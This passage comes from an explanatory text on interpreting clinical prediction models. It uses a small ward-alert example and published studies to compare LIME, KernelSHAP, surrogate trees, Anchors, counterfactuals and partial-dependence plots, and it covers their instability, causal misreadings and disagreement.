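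| How to simulate patients | One input at a time, with every range equally likely |
| Number of simulated patients | 5,000 |
| Kernel width | √(0.75 × number of inputs) |
| Form of the surrogate | Linear, with a slight penalty on large coefficients |

(The user also decides how many inputs to show.)

Reassuringly, they found that if the risk model is itself linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and an input that the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. In an earlier experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of book and film reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. But identifying the right words is easier than getting their weights right, and a clinical model with strong interactions is harder to explain than these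 classifiers.

The default neighbourhood is hardly local. With the width in the table, a simulated patient who differs from the real one in every input still has about half the weight of one who matches in every input, however many inputs there are. On the ward, w is 0.8 and the coefficients are about 22, 22 and 25, close to the fit that treats all patients equally. Despite the word "local" in the method's name, the coefficients don't specifically describe patients very like this one.

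Narrowing the width also causes problems. At very small widths, the penalty outweighs the data and all the coefficients shrink towards zero. At intermediate widths, Garreau and von Luxburg found that a coefficient could change sign. In their model of wine quality, the same measurement counted for the prediction at one width and against it at another. They therefore recommend a wide kernel, which avoids these erratic results but makes the explanation much less local.

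The four ranges also affect the explanations. Suppose the boundaries for systolic blood pressure fall at 110, 125 and 140. A patient at 80, who may be in shock, falls in the same range as a patient at 109. If their other inputs also share ranges, LIME gives both patients the same explanation, apart from noise, even if the model gives them very different risks. A patient at 111 could get a very different explanation. The boundaries depend on how patients' values are distributed, so they may not fall where the risk changes.

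Changing the number of ranges can even remove an input from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model of ten evenly spread inputs for a case with middling values. The coefficients were clearly nonzero with four ranges but all close to zero with five. For a linear model, each coefficient depends on the gap between the average value in the patient's range and the average in the other ranges. With five ranges, middling values fall in the middle range, where the average equals that of the rest. A doctor would then see an input as unimportant even though it is important in the model.

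LIME simulates each input separately, so, like marginal removal, it produces impossible patients, such as one whose mean blood pressure is above the systolic. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this among LIME's main weaknesses, along with the difficulty of setting the width when there are many inputs. *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) adds that a linear surrogate loses any non-linear effect, such as a risk that rises at both very low and very high blood pressure. The default ranges partly address this by letting LIME compare the patient's range with the others, but they do not help with interactions. Neither set of ward coefficients shows that low oxygen and fast breathing are dangerous mainly in combination.

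### Why repeated runs differ

LIME simulates new patients each time it runs, so it can give different explanations for the same patient and model. *Green LIME* (2025) describes this instability as the most frequent criticism of the method. Distant patients have quite a lot of weight at the default width, although Ribeiro and colleagues had called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" on the grounds that such patients have little.

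In the ward model, the variation comes from the interaction. Without it, a linear surrogate would fit every simulated patient exactly, and every run would return the same coefficients. The interaction makes the surrogate 7.5 points too high for some kinds of patient and 7.5 too low for others, so the coefficients depend on how many of each kind a run includes. Low oxygen and fast breathing have equal coefficients on average over many runs. If the explanation shows only the top two inputs, it will list the long stay and then whichever of the other two has a slightly larger coefficient by chance. Simulating more patients makes the coefficients vary less between runs, but chance still determines which of the two is listed.

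Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, measured the instability on three medical datasets. They ran LIME ten times for one randomly chosen patient in each and compared the lists of selected inputs by their Jaccard distance, which is 0% for identical lists and 100% for lists with nothing in common. The averages were:

| Data | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9% | 58% |
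| Liver disease | 18% | 55% |
| Hepatitis | 16% | 39% |

Two lists of five inputs that share only three have a distance of 57%. These figures come from one patient per dataset, so they show that the problem can be large but not how common it is.

Zafar and Khan's remedy, DLIME, replaces the simulated patients with real ones. It sorts the training data into clusters of similar patients, finds the training patient nearest to the one in question, and fits a linear model to that patient's cluster. Nothing in the procedure is random, so repeated runs give the same explanation. It also avoids fitting the linear model to patients who could not exist.

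Zero distance is weak evidence of a good explanation, though. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines which patients LIME simulates, would also produce it without making the explanations more faithful. DLIME's neighbourhoods are also coarse, because the method divided each of the three datasets into just two clusters, and the hepatitis data had only 80 usable patients. Zafar and Khan accept that small clusters could make the local model inaccurate, but they compared only stability.

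*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) distinguishes stability, which means that explanations for one patient agree across runs, from regularity, which means that explanations for similar patients agree. DLIME guarantees stability but may have poor regularity, because two similar patients on opposite sides of a cluster boundary get explanations based on entirely different people.

Simulating more patients is a simpler remedy. Dhaubhadel et al. (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, used 100,000 variations of each cancer pathology report, twenty times the default for tabular data, and found that the explanations stayed stable when they repeated the process on a sample of reports. In Garreau and von Luxburg's theory, the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of simulated patients grows, although a narrow kernel with more than about ten inputs may need an impractical number.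 These values still depend on the kernel width and the ranges, so a stable explanation can be an artefact of the settings.

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogues nearly fifty variants of LIME. S-LIME calculates how many simulated patients are needed for a stable explanation, BayLIME can use prior knowledge to stabilise the coefficients, and OptiLIME searches for a width that balances stability against fidelity. For models that predict how long patients survive, SurvLIME uses a Cox model, the standard regression for survival times, as the surrogate. Half of the catalogued papers came without code, and many compared their variant only with the original LIME. Almost any variant can therefore be presented as an improvement, and there is little basis for choosing between them.

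### KernelSHAP is also a surrogate

The previous section mentioned that KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear fit. That fit is a version of LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's objective produces exact Shapley values if the user drops the penalty Ω and replaces the exponential weights with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where M is the number of inputs, k is the number that keep the real patient's values, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M. This forces the surrogate to match the model exactly for the reference patient and for the patient being explained.

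On the ward, with a healthy reference patient, the other six kinds of patient each have a weight of 1/3. The best fit is then 5 + 20·O + 20·R + 25·L, and its coefficients are the Shapley values from the previous section. The linear surrogate that weights all eight kinds of patient equally has the same coefficients but a different constant, so it gives the ward patient 62.5%, while the Shapley version gives the correct 70%.

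The coefficients match only because the ward model has no interaction among three inputs. If it added another 12 points for patients with all three, each input's Shapley value would rise by 4 and its coefficient in the equal-weight fit would rise by 3. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) makes the general point that the Shapley weights and LIME's usual weights treat non-linear effects differently.

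LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the patient. KernelSHAP's Shapley weights are highest for simulated patients who keep nearly all of the real patient's values and for those who keep nearly none. KernelSHAP therefore fits the comparison between the patient and the reference rather than the area around the patient, and it is local only in the sense that it explains one prediction.

Padmanabhan and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to one patient's prediction from a random forest for heart disease. The type of chest pain had the largest SHAP contribution of any input, −0.15, but its LIME figure was only −0.02. The slope of a segment of the heart tracing had the largest LIME figure, +0.19, and a SHAP figure of +0.14. The researchers also note that LIME's figures, unlike SHAP's, do not add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, so a reader cannot check them against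 a total.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) places KernelSHAP in a general scheme in which the user picks a class of simple models, a way of perturbing the inputs and a measure of error. On this view, LIME and KernelSHAP are different settings of one procedure. Their agreement about a patient is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods, because both fit a linear model and usually simulate patients in the same way.

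KernelSHAP shares LIME's randomness. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) adds confidence intervals and a way to work out how many samples are enough, and suggests that similar tools could help LIME. The variation between runs is sometimes negligible. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), repeated runs of SHAP on a diabetes dataset gave almost identical results.

### One surrogate for every patient

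The linear model that fits all eight kinds of patient equally can also serve as a global surrogate for the ward. This table compares its predictions with the model's:

| Inputs present | Model | Surrogate | Model alerts at 40%? | Surrogate alerts at 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | −2.5% | No | No |
| O | 10% | 17.5% | No | No |
| R | 10% | 17.5% | No | No |
| L | 30% | 22.5% | No | No |
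| O and R | 45% | 37.5% | Yes | **No** |
| O and L | 35% | 42.5% | No | **Yes** |
| R and L | 35% | 42.5% | No | **Yes** |
| O, R and L | 70% | 62.5% | Yes | Yes |

For predicted risks, the usual measure of a surrogate's fidelity to the model is R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ (model − surrogate)² / Σ (model − average)² = 1 − 450/3,300 = 0.86

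The surrogate puts three of the eight kinds of patient on the wrong side of the alert threshold, even though its R² is 86% and none of its predictions is off by more than 7.5 points. It fails to flag the patient with low oxygen and fast breathing, the combination that the model rates as most dangerous, and ranks that patient below two that the model rates as safer.

The result can be worse on a more realistic ward, where most patients have none of the three inputs. Suppose each input is present in one patient in five, independently of the others. The best linear surrogate is then 3.8 + 11·O + 11·R + 25·L. Its R² is again 86%, and it makes the same alert decision as the model for 97% of patients. But the model alerts for only 4% of patients, and the surrogate misses four out of five of those. (The coefficient for low oxygen has also fallen from 20 to 11, although the risk model is the same.)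 An average over all patients can hide almost any error that affects few of them, and it can also hide lower fidelity for one group of patients.

The same caution applies to local surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well LIME's linear model fits the simulated patients and showing the user the result. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, does this with a local R². A low R² is a useful warning, but a high one is less informative because it describes the fit to simulated cases, some of which could not exist. The narrow ward surrogate has an R² of 100%, but a perfect fit was almost guaranteed because the surrogate has four numbers to adjust and only four patients to fit.

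Markus and colleagues divide the faithfulness of an explanation into completeness and soundness. An explanation is complete if it contains enough to work out the model's output for any input, and sound if what it contains is correct. The linear surrogate for the ward is complete, since it gives a risk for every patient, but it isn't sound. A single R² doesn't measure the two properties separately.

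Developers can also get a general view of a model without a global surrogate by reading a well-chosen set of local explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues' SP-LIME picks a few cases whose explanations together cover as many of the important inputs as possible without repetition. They tested it with two text classifiers. One scored 94% on held-out documents from its original source but 57% on web pages from elsewhere, and the other scored 89% and 69%. Most volunteers who saw explanations picked the classifier that did better on the web pages, and SP-LIME's choice of cases helped them. In medicine, external validation would show such a difference directly, but a team that has no outside data yet could still learn something from the explanations.

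### Trees as surrogates

Surrogates can also be nonlinear. In the 1990s, well before LIME, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed Trepan, which imitates a neural network with a decision tree. A tree normally runs short of data as it grows, because each split leaves fewer patients in each branch. When a branch has too few, Trepan creates extra cases and labels them with the network's predictions. Later work, called model extraction, uses the same idea. The researcher estimates how the inputs are distributed, draws new cases from that distribution, runs the complex model on them and grows a tree from the results.

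A tree can represent the interaction that the linear surrogate misses. For the ward, a tree needs two checks, first whether oxygen is low and then, if it is, whether breathing is fast. It predicts an alert when both are true. This tree agrees with the model's alert decision for all eight kinds of patient.

If the same tree predicts the average risk at each of its three endpoints, its R² is only 61%, because it ignores the long stay. The linear surrogate is clearly better by R², even though the tree matches the risk model on every alert. Researchers who report a surrogate's fidelity therefore need to say which output they measured. For a model that triggers an urgent review, agreement on the alerts probably matters most.

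AraucanaXAI, which researchers at the University of Pavia developed for clinical use, fits a small decision tree around one patient. It takes the training patients most similar to that patient, adds artificial patients that lie between them, labels the whole set with the risk model's predictions, and fits the tree to that set. The path the patient follows through the tree is the explanation. As with LIME, the user must choose how many neighbours to include. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods in Combating Pandemics* (2021) describes a study of COVID-19 records that also fitted a decision tree to a random forest's output for one patient at a time.

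Orłowska, in *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, tested Araucana trees and Shapley values with ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, using a model that sorted COVID-19 patients into those to admit and those to discharge. The clinicians rated the Shapley values as easier to understand and the trees as more work, even though a path through a tree resembles a clinical protocol. Infectious disease doctors preferred the Shapley values, and emergency room doctors liked both. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that interactions take readers some effort to follow, since Orłowska attributes the Shapley values' advantage to their being simple sums.

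### Anchors: a rule that is enough

The inventors of LIME later proposed Anchors, which explains a decision with a single rule. The rule lists a few of the patient's inputs which, if they stay as they are, almost guarantee the same decision whatever the other inputs are. Sarpong and Commey give the condition as

P( f(z) = f(x) | A(z) = 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where A(z) = 1 means that the simulated patient z satisfies the rule, f is now the decision (alert or no alert) and δ is the error rate that the user will tolerate. The probability on the left is the rule's precision. Among the rules that are precise enough, Anchors looks for one with high coverage, meaning that it applies to many patients.

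On the ward, these are some of the rules that the patient with all three inputs satisfies:

| Rule | Kinds of patient it covers | Of these, how many get an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 4 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Low oxygen | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Low oxygen and long stay | 2 of 8 | 1 of 2 |
| Low oxygen and fast breathing | 2 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| All three | 1 of 8 | 1 of 1 |

The best rule is "low oxygen and fast breathing". It guarantees an alert and covers twice as many kinds of patient as the rule with all three inputs. It leaves out the long stay, which has the largest Shapley value when the reference patient is healthy.

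The two methods give different answers because one explains the risk and the other explains the alert. The long stay adds 25 points to the risk, more than any other single input. It has no effect on whether this ward sends an alert, because one of the four kinds of patient with a long stay gets an alert, the same proportion as the two in eight overall. Shapley values for the alert would give half the credit to low oxygen, half to fast breathing and none to the long stay. A nurse who wants to know why the alert was sent needs the rule, while a doctor who wants to know why the risk is 70% rather than 45% needs to know about the long stay, which accounts for all of the difference.

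The rule also depends on the threshold. If the ward sent alerts at 30%, a long stay alone would be enough to trigger one, and this would become the best rule because it covers half the kinds of patient. At 60%, a rule would need all three inputs.

In Markus and colleagues' terms, the rule is sound but incomplete. It is true of the model, but it gives no patient's risk and does not cover patients who do not meet it.

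Soundness is easy to check on the ward, where the rule covers only two rows of the table. For a model like eCARTv5, Anchors has to estimate the precision from simulated patients, so the guarantee holds only for patients like those. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) warns that local explanations found this way can be too optimistic, because the model may make a different decision for some patient who satisfies the rule. For boosted trees, the paper's method translates the model into logical constraints and searches all possible inputs for such a patient. If it finds one, it adds conditions until the rule holds for every possible input. The corrected rule can be longer and therefore apply to fewer patients.

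## What-if explanations and the difference between model and illness

A nurse who has just received an alert may not want to know how to divide the 70% among the inputs. The more useful question might be what would have to be different for the alert to stop. A counterfactual explanation answers it with a small change to the patient's inputs that would change the model's output to a chosen result. For the ward patient, who has all three abnormal inputs, there are only seven possible changes:

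| Inputs made normal | Risk | Alert at 40%? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 35% | No |
| Breathing | 35% | No |
| Length of stay | 45% | Yes |
| Oxygen and breathing | 30% | No |
| Oxygen and length of stay | 10% | No |
| Breathing and length of stay | 10% | No |
| All three | 5% | No |

Correcting either the oxygen or the breathing cancels the alert, but removing the long stay does not.

### Searching for the smallest change

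A model with 97 inputs has far too many possible changes to list, so software has to search for a small one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the method that most later work builds on. For a patient x and a target output y′, the search looks for an altered patient x′ that minimises

λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model. The first term measures how far the new output is from the target, and d measures how far the altered patient is from the real one. The software raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

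d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how far patients' values of input k typically lie from the median. Dividing by it puts inputs such as heart rate and temperature on comparable scales.

The absolute differences keep the explanation short. If d used squares, changing two inputs by one unit each would cost 2 and changing one input by two units would cost 4, so the search would tend to spread the change over many inputs. With absolute differences both cost 2, and the search can put the whole change into whichever input has the most effect. (The formula needs adapting for uncommon yes/no inputs. If fewer than half the patients have low oxygen, the median is 0, the median absolute deviation is also 0, and the distance divides by zero.)

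Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that estimates diabetes risk from eight inputs. For each woman in the data, they searched for changes to the inputs that would give her a risk score of 0.5. One woman would have scored 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin had been 154.3. Another needed changes to both insulin and glucose.

The choice of distance can matter more than anything else in the search. In a second experiment, a network predicted law students' first-year grades. For one student with an earlier grade average of 2.7, the counterfactual found with unscaled squared differences raised that average to 8.4, far above the top of the usual four-point scale. For the same student and network, the formula above left the average unchanged and raised the entrance exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

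### Several answers, impossible patients and fixed inputs

The ward patient has two equally small counterfactuals, normal oxygen and normal breathing. Software that returns only one of them leaves the nurse thinking that the other input doesn't matter. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, found by restarting the search from random points, but separate searches can end at the same answer. DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations) searches for a whole set at once. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) describes DiCE as minimising the average gap between the model's output and the target, plus the average distance from the patient's actual values, minus a term that grows as the counterfactuals become less alike.

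Counterfactuals, like Anchors rules, depend on the alert threshold. At a threshold of 30%, every counterfactual for this patient would have to include a shorter stay. Nobody can shorten a stay that has already happened, so staff could not act on any of them.

Counterfactuals can test attributions. Mothilal and Tan took the inputs that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, let only one of them change at a time, and counted how often DiCE could still reverse the decision. On a set of German credit records with 20 inputs, changing any one of the top three never worked in more than half of the attempts, while changing the other 17 almost always did. That comparison is a little unfair, since 17 inputs offer many more ways to reverse a decision than one. Stronger evidence comes from a hospital model with 222 inputs that predicts admission from the emergency department. Changing LIME's third-ranked input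 produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about a quarter of the patients, that third input was the severity level the triage nurse had assigned. A doctor who assumes that changing LIME's top-ranked input would change the decision will often be wrong.

Some counterfactuals describe people who could not exist. In the law school experiment, the data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned −1.0 for one student until Wachter and colleagues restricted it to those two values. They also limited the diabetes inputs to the range in the training data, but limits on single inputs cannot rule out impossible combinations, such as a mean blood pressure above the systolic pressure. *CountARFactuals* (2024) introduces a method that learns from the data which values occur together and searches among those combinations. In simulations, the method found more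 plausible counterfactuals than competing methods.

Other counterfactuals are possible but useless as advice. In *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease*, one of the changes that turn a low-risk patient into a high-risk one is an increase in age. This is informative about the model, but a high-risk patient cannot become younger. DiCE lets the user limit how much each input can change, and *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* uses such limits throughout, but someone with clinical knowledge still has to choose them.

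### The same question across many patients

A developer might want to know what would happen to everyone's predicted risk if one input changed. Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, gives the average answer. The software sets the input to the same value for every patient, leaves their other inputs alone, and averages the predictions:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, xᵢ)

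where v is the chosen value, xᵢ stands for patient i's other inputs and the sum runs over all n patients. If the eight kinds of ward patient are equally common, the average risk is 20% with everyone's oxygen normal and 40% with everyone's oxygen low.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing a separate line for each patient instead, called an individual conditional expectation curve. The four lines for the ward run from 5% to 10%, 30% to 35%, 10% to 45% and 35% to 70%. The partial dependence line is their average and rises by 20 points, but each patient's line rises by either 5 or 35.

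An average curve can be flat even when the input affects everyone. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which raising one input lowered the outcome for half and raised it equally for the other half. The partial dependence plot of a boosted-tree model showed almost no effect, while the individual curves clearly split into a rising group and a falling group. A drug dose that helps some patients and harms others could produce the same pattern.

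Both kinds of plot fail when inputs are correlated, because setting everyone's systolic pressure to 80 creates the same impossible patients as marginal removal. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, points out that flexible models such as trees can't be expected to predict reliably so far from their training data. On individual curves, a dot at each patient's real value at least shows how far the curve extends from it.

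One could instead average the predictions only for patients whose systolic pressure is actually near 80. This avoids impossible patients but mixes up the effects of correlated inputs. For example, the earlier model adds 20 points for a low mean pressure and ignores systolic pressure. Because patients with a low systolic pressure also have a low mean, the plot would still fall from 25% to 5% as systolic pressure rises.

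Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects, works with small differences. The software divides systolic pressure into narrow bands. For the real patients between 80 and 85, say, it calculates the predictions at 85 and at 80 and averages the differences. It does the same in every band and adds up the results from left to right. For a smooth model this amounts to

ALE(v) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x₁ | x₁ = z ] dz − constant

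where x₁ is the input in question and the integral runs from its lowest value up to v. The plot for the model that ignores systolic pressure is correctly flat, and no patient moves far from their real values. The cost is that each band contains different patients, so when effects vary between people the full curve may not describe anyone. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, extend the idea to rankings of inputs.

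### Changing a reading without changing the illness

All of these methods describe what would happen to the model's output, and it is very tempting to read them as describing what would happen to the patient. Suppose a nurse gives the ward patient oxygen through a mask and the reading returns to normal. The predicted risk falls from 70% to 35% and the alert stops. If pneumonia caused the low reading, the patient still has pneumonia. The oxygen may well help, but the model's arithmetic is no evidence that it halves the risk, since a real model would have learned the 35% largely from patients who were never short of oxygen. (The two points that NEWS2 adds for extra oxygen partly allow for this.)

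Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats the inputs as independent and uses no causal knowledge. They defend this by arguing that one important use of a counterfactual is to check the data. If the oxygen probe had slipped off the patient's finger and the true reading was normal, then the model should have predicted 35%. The counterfactual is correct for that purpose but becomes misleading when someone uses it as a treatment plan.

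A plan has to allow for treatment changing several inputs at once. For example, treating the pneumonia can slow the patient's breathing as well as raise the oxygen, which takes the prediction to 30% instead of 35%. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) show in *Algorithmic Recourse* that, for this reason, actions based on the nearest counterfactual may be inefficient or impossible.

Treatment can also change a model's inputs without changing the outcome. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid partly by their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may pass the screen while remaining just as infectious. König and colleagues tested this on simulated data with known causes, including a set modelled on a real Covid screening tool. When the prediction could easily be changed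 without changing the real condition, counterfactual explanations almost never led to real improvement. Their own method, which searches only for changes to causes of the outcome, did lead to improvement, but it was given the correct causal knowledge.

Many inputs to clinical models, like the cough, are signs of disease. The heart disease study illustrates counterfactuals with a patient whose cholesterol falls and whose ST-segment depression, a sign of heart strain seen on the heart tracing, drops from 1.8 to 0.4. Doctors can treat the cholesterol directly, but they can't do the same for the ST-segment depression because it is a sign of the disease. The hepatitis C study looks for changes in blood markers that would move a prediction of cirrhosis towards healthy, and proposes comparing them with the changes seen in patients whose antiviral treatment worked. This is a sensible way to check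 whether the altered patient is realistic, but it cannot show that changing the markers by some other means would heal the liver.

### A simulation in which the causes are known

With real records, nobody can be certain which inputs are causes. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, therefore invented a population and chose what causes what. In this population, smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease. Diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Age and kidney disease each make a hospital stay more likely, and age also directly raises the risk of kidney disease.

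They then trained a boosted-tree model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients to diagnose kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescription. On 100,000 further patients its AUROC was 0.80 and it was well calibrated, so by the usual standards it was a good model. They explained it with TreeSHAP. Anyone who read the SHAP plot as a list of causes would have been wrong about three of the four inputs:

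| Input | True role | In the SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | Not a cause | Most important |
| Age | Raises risk | Appears to lower risk |
| Smoking | Raises risk, through blood pressure | Least important |

Smoking ranked last because the model already had blood pressure. When a patient is known to have high blood pressure, adding that smoking caused it improves the prediction little. Insulin ranked first because the data did not record diabetes, and an insulin prescription is an excellent sign of it. A doctor who stopped the insulin to reduce the risk would not prevent kidney disease and would probably harm the patient.

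The result for age is the least intuitive. It arises because the data contain only people in hospital, which creates what statisticians call collider bias. In an invented population, 40 of 1,000 younger people and 100 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease. All of them go into hospital, as do 60 of the other younger people and 300 of the other older people, for unrelated reasons. Kidney disease then affects 40% of the 100 younger patients and 25% of the 400 older patients. Older people have two and a half times the risk in the population but a lower risk in hospital, because they are admitted more often for other reasons.

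The SHAP values in this simulation correctly described what the model does, and the model's behavior is right for predicting kidney disease in that hospital. Carriero and colleagues add that a readable model would not have helped, because the coefficients of an ordinary regression are easily misread in the same way. The simulation is a constructed case with four inputs, so it can't show how often real models behave this way. But each of its three structures is common in medicine, and a real model with a hundred inputs may contain many of them.

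### What an odd explanation proves

Clinicians often judge a model by whether its explanations make medical sense. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* includes this in a formal assessment, asking clinicians to rate how relevant, coherent and actionable an explanation is. The simulation shows a weakness in this approach. Most doctors would object to a model in which age protects against kidney disease, yet removing age would make this model perform worse. An implausible explanation is a reason to investigate the model, but there may be nothing wrong with it.

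A coefficient with a surprising sign is a reason to check how the data came about. The sign can come from which patients got into the dataset, as with age, or from the care they received, as with the asthma patients. It can also be an accident of fitting. Markus, Kors and colleagues report in *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care* that even the signs of a model's coefficients are unstable in real health data. What to do next depends on the cause. If the sign comes from studying only inpatients, the model may be fine on the wards but unsafe in general practice, which external validation there would reveal.

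Plausible explanations can also hide faults. *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* reports that blood pressure drugs had high SHAP values in a model meant to predict new cases of hypertension. The drugs were a plausible predictor, but some of these patients probably had hypertension already, without a diagnosis code in the data. After consulting clinicians, the researchers removed those patients and retrained the model, and the AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.922. The SHAP values helped reveal the fault only because someone asked why the drugs were there, and the model's overall accuracy would not have revealed it.

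A plausible explanation also does not justify treating the factor it highlights. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of models for a severe gallbladder infection, discusses a study in which SHAP gave weight to low potassium or sodium. Of the patients with the severe form, 87.7% had low levels, compared with 48.1% of the others. The review warns against calling this a new risk factor, because the low levels might reflect how ill the patients already were, their treatment, or when staff took the blood. If so, correcting the potassium would not prevent gangrene, though there may be other good reasons to correct it.

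### Models that predict under an intervention

One reply is to build the causal question into the model. A model can estimate a patient's risk with and without a particular treatment, rather than under whatever care similar patients usually get. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge such models, known as prediction-under-intervention models. The difference between the estimates with and without treatment is then a what-if explanation about the patient.

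The insulin example shows what this takes. Imagine 1,000 patients of whom 200 have diabetes, and suppose that insulin has no effect at all on kidney disease:

| | Kidney disease, on insulin | Kidney disease, not on insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| No diabetes | No patients | 40 of 800 |
| Everyone | 30 of 100 (30%) | 70 of 900 (8%) |

The bottom row makes insulin look dangerous. Comparing like with like, within the patients who have diabetes, shows no difference. The general rule, called back-door adjustment, is

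P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where Y is the outcome, X the treatment, Z the characteristics to adjust for, and the sum runs over the values z. The term do(X = x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, as opposed to merely observing it.

The rule works only if Z accounts for everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, so it fails if, as in the simulation, nobody recorded diabetes. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* adds that Z must not include anything the treatment affects. For example, adjusting for blood sugar measured after the insulin could hide part of the insulin's effect. Each kind of patient must also sometimes get each treatment. Nobody without diabetes took insulin in the table, so the data contain no evidence of its effect on them, and the formula works only for the 200 patients with diabetes.

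König and colleagues admit that the assumption of no unrecorded common causes is difficult to test, and that researchers rarely know all the causal relationships. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatment by chance. Where there is no trial, *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* suggests methods such as target-trial emulation, in which researchers analyse records as if they came from a trial they specified in advance. This makes the question precise, but it can't recover a diagnosis that was never recorded.

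Carriero and colleagues argue that even in a successful model of this kind, the causal assumptions usually hold for at most one input, typically the treatment. If a hospital built a ward model to compare risk with and without a particular antibiotic, a doctor could use the difference between the two predictions to help decide whether to prescribe it. But the SHAP values for age, oxygen and length of stay in the same model would still only describe associations.

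## How far the methods agree on patients, and how often they are right

Explanation disagreement occurs when two methods explain the same prediction by the same model differently. On the ward model, this can happen without either method being wrong. Studies of real patient records show how much the methods disagree, and a few also check the explanations against something known.

### Measuring agreement

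Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by asking 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They looked instead at which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures, of which clinical studies mostly use three:

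- Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k inputs that two explanations share. Two lists of five with three inputs in common score 60%.
- Sign agreement counts a shared input only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction in both explanations.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a whole list. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

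The same two explanations can score perfectly on some of these measures and as badly as possible on another. For the ward patient, SHAP with a healthy reference gives 20 points to low oxygen, 20 to fast breathing and 25 to the long stay. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives 35, 35 and 25. Feature agreement on the top three is perfect because there are only three inputs. Sign agreement is also perfect. But the rank correlation is −1, the worst possible, because the long stay comes first in one list and last in the other.

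Feature agreement also depends on how many inputs the model has. Two lists of k inputs picked at random from n share k²/n inputs on average. For lists of five, that is about two inputs if the model has 12 and a quarter of an input if it has 97. Sharing two of the top five is therefore no better than chance for the smaller model but well above chance for eCARTv5.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods and 21 had often met disagreement between them. They then applied six methods to eight types of model and four datasets, and found frequent disagreement across all kinds of model and data. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses described either an arbitrary way of settling disagreements, such as trusting a favourite method, or no way at all. The interviewees worked in technology and finance, so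 the study does not show how hospitals handle the problem.

### Deterioration and readmission in two Australian hospitals

The most detailed clinical comparison is by Brankovic and colleagues, whose ranking of vital signs came up earlier. They used records from two hospitals. For adults on acute wards, the models predicted a red-flag deterioration alert within eight hours. For patients at a children's hospital, the models predicted readmission within 30 days.

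For each task they trained a logistic regression, a gradient-boosted tree model and a neural network, five times each. They explained the trees with SHAP and the network with both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition. For the regression they read off the coefficients. The comparison for individual patients covered only those whose deterioration or readmission the models had correctly predicted:

| Explanations agree on | Deterioration | Readmission |
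|---|---|---|
| The top input | 84% | 55% |
| The top two, in either order | 20% | Under 1% |
| The top three | Under 3% | – |

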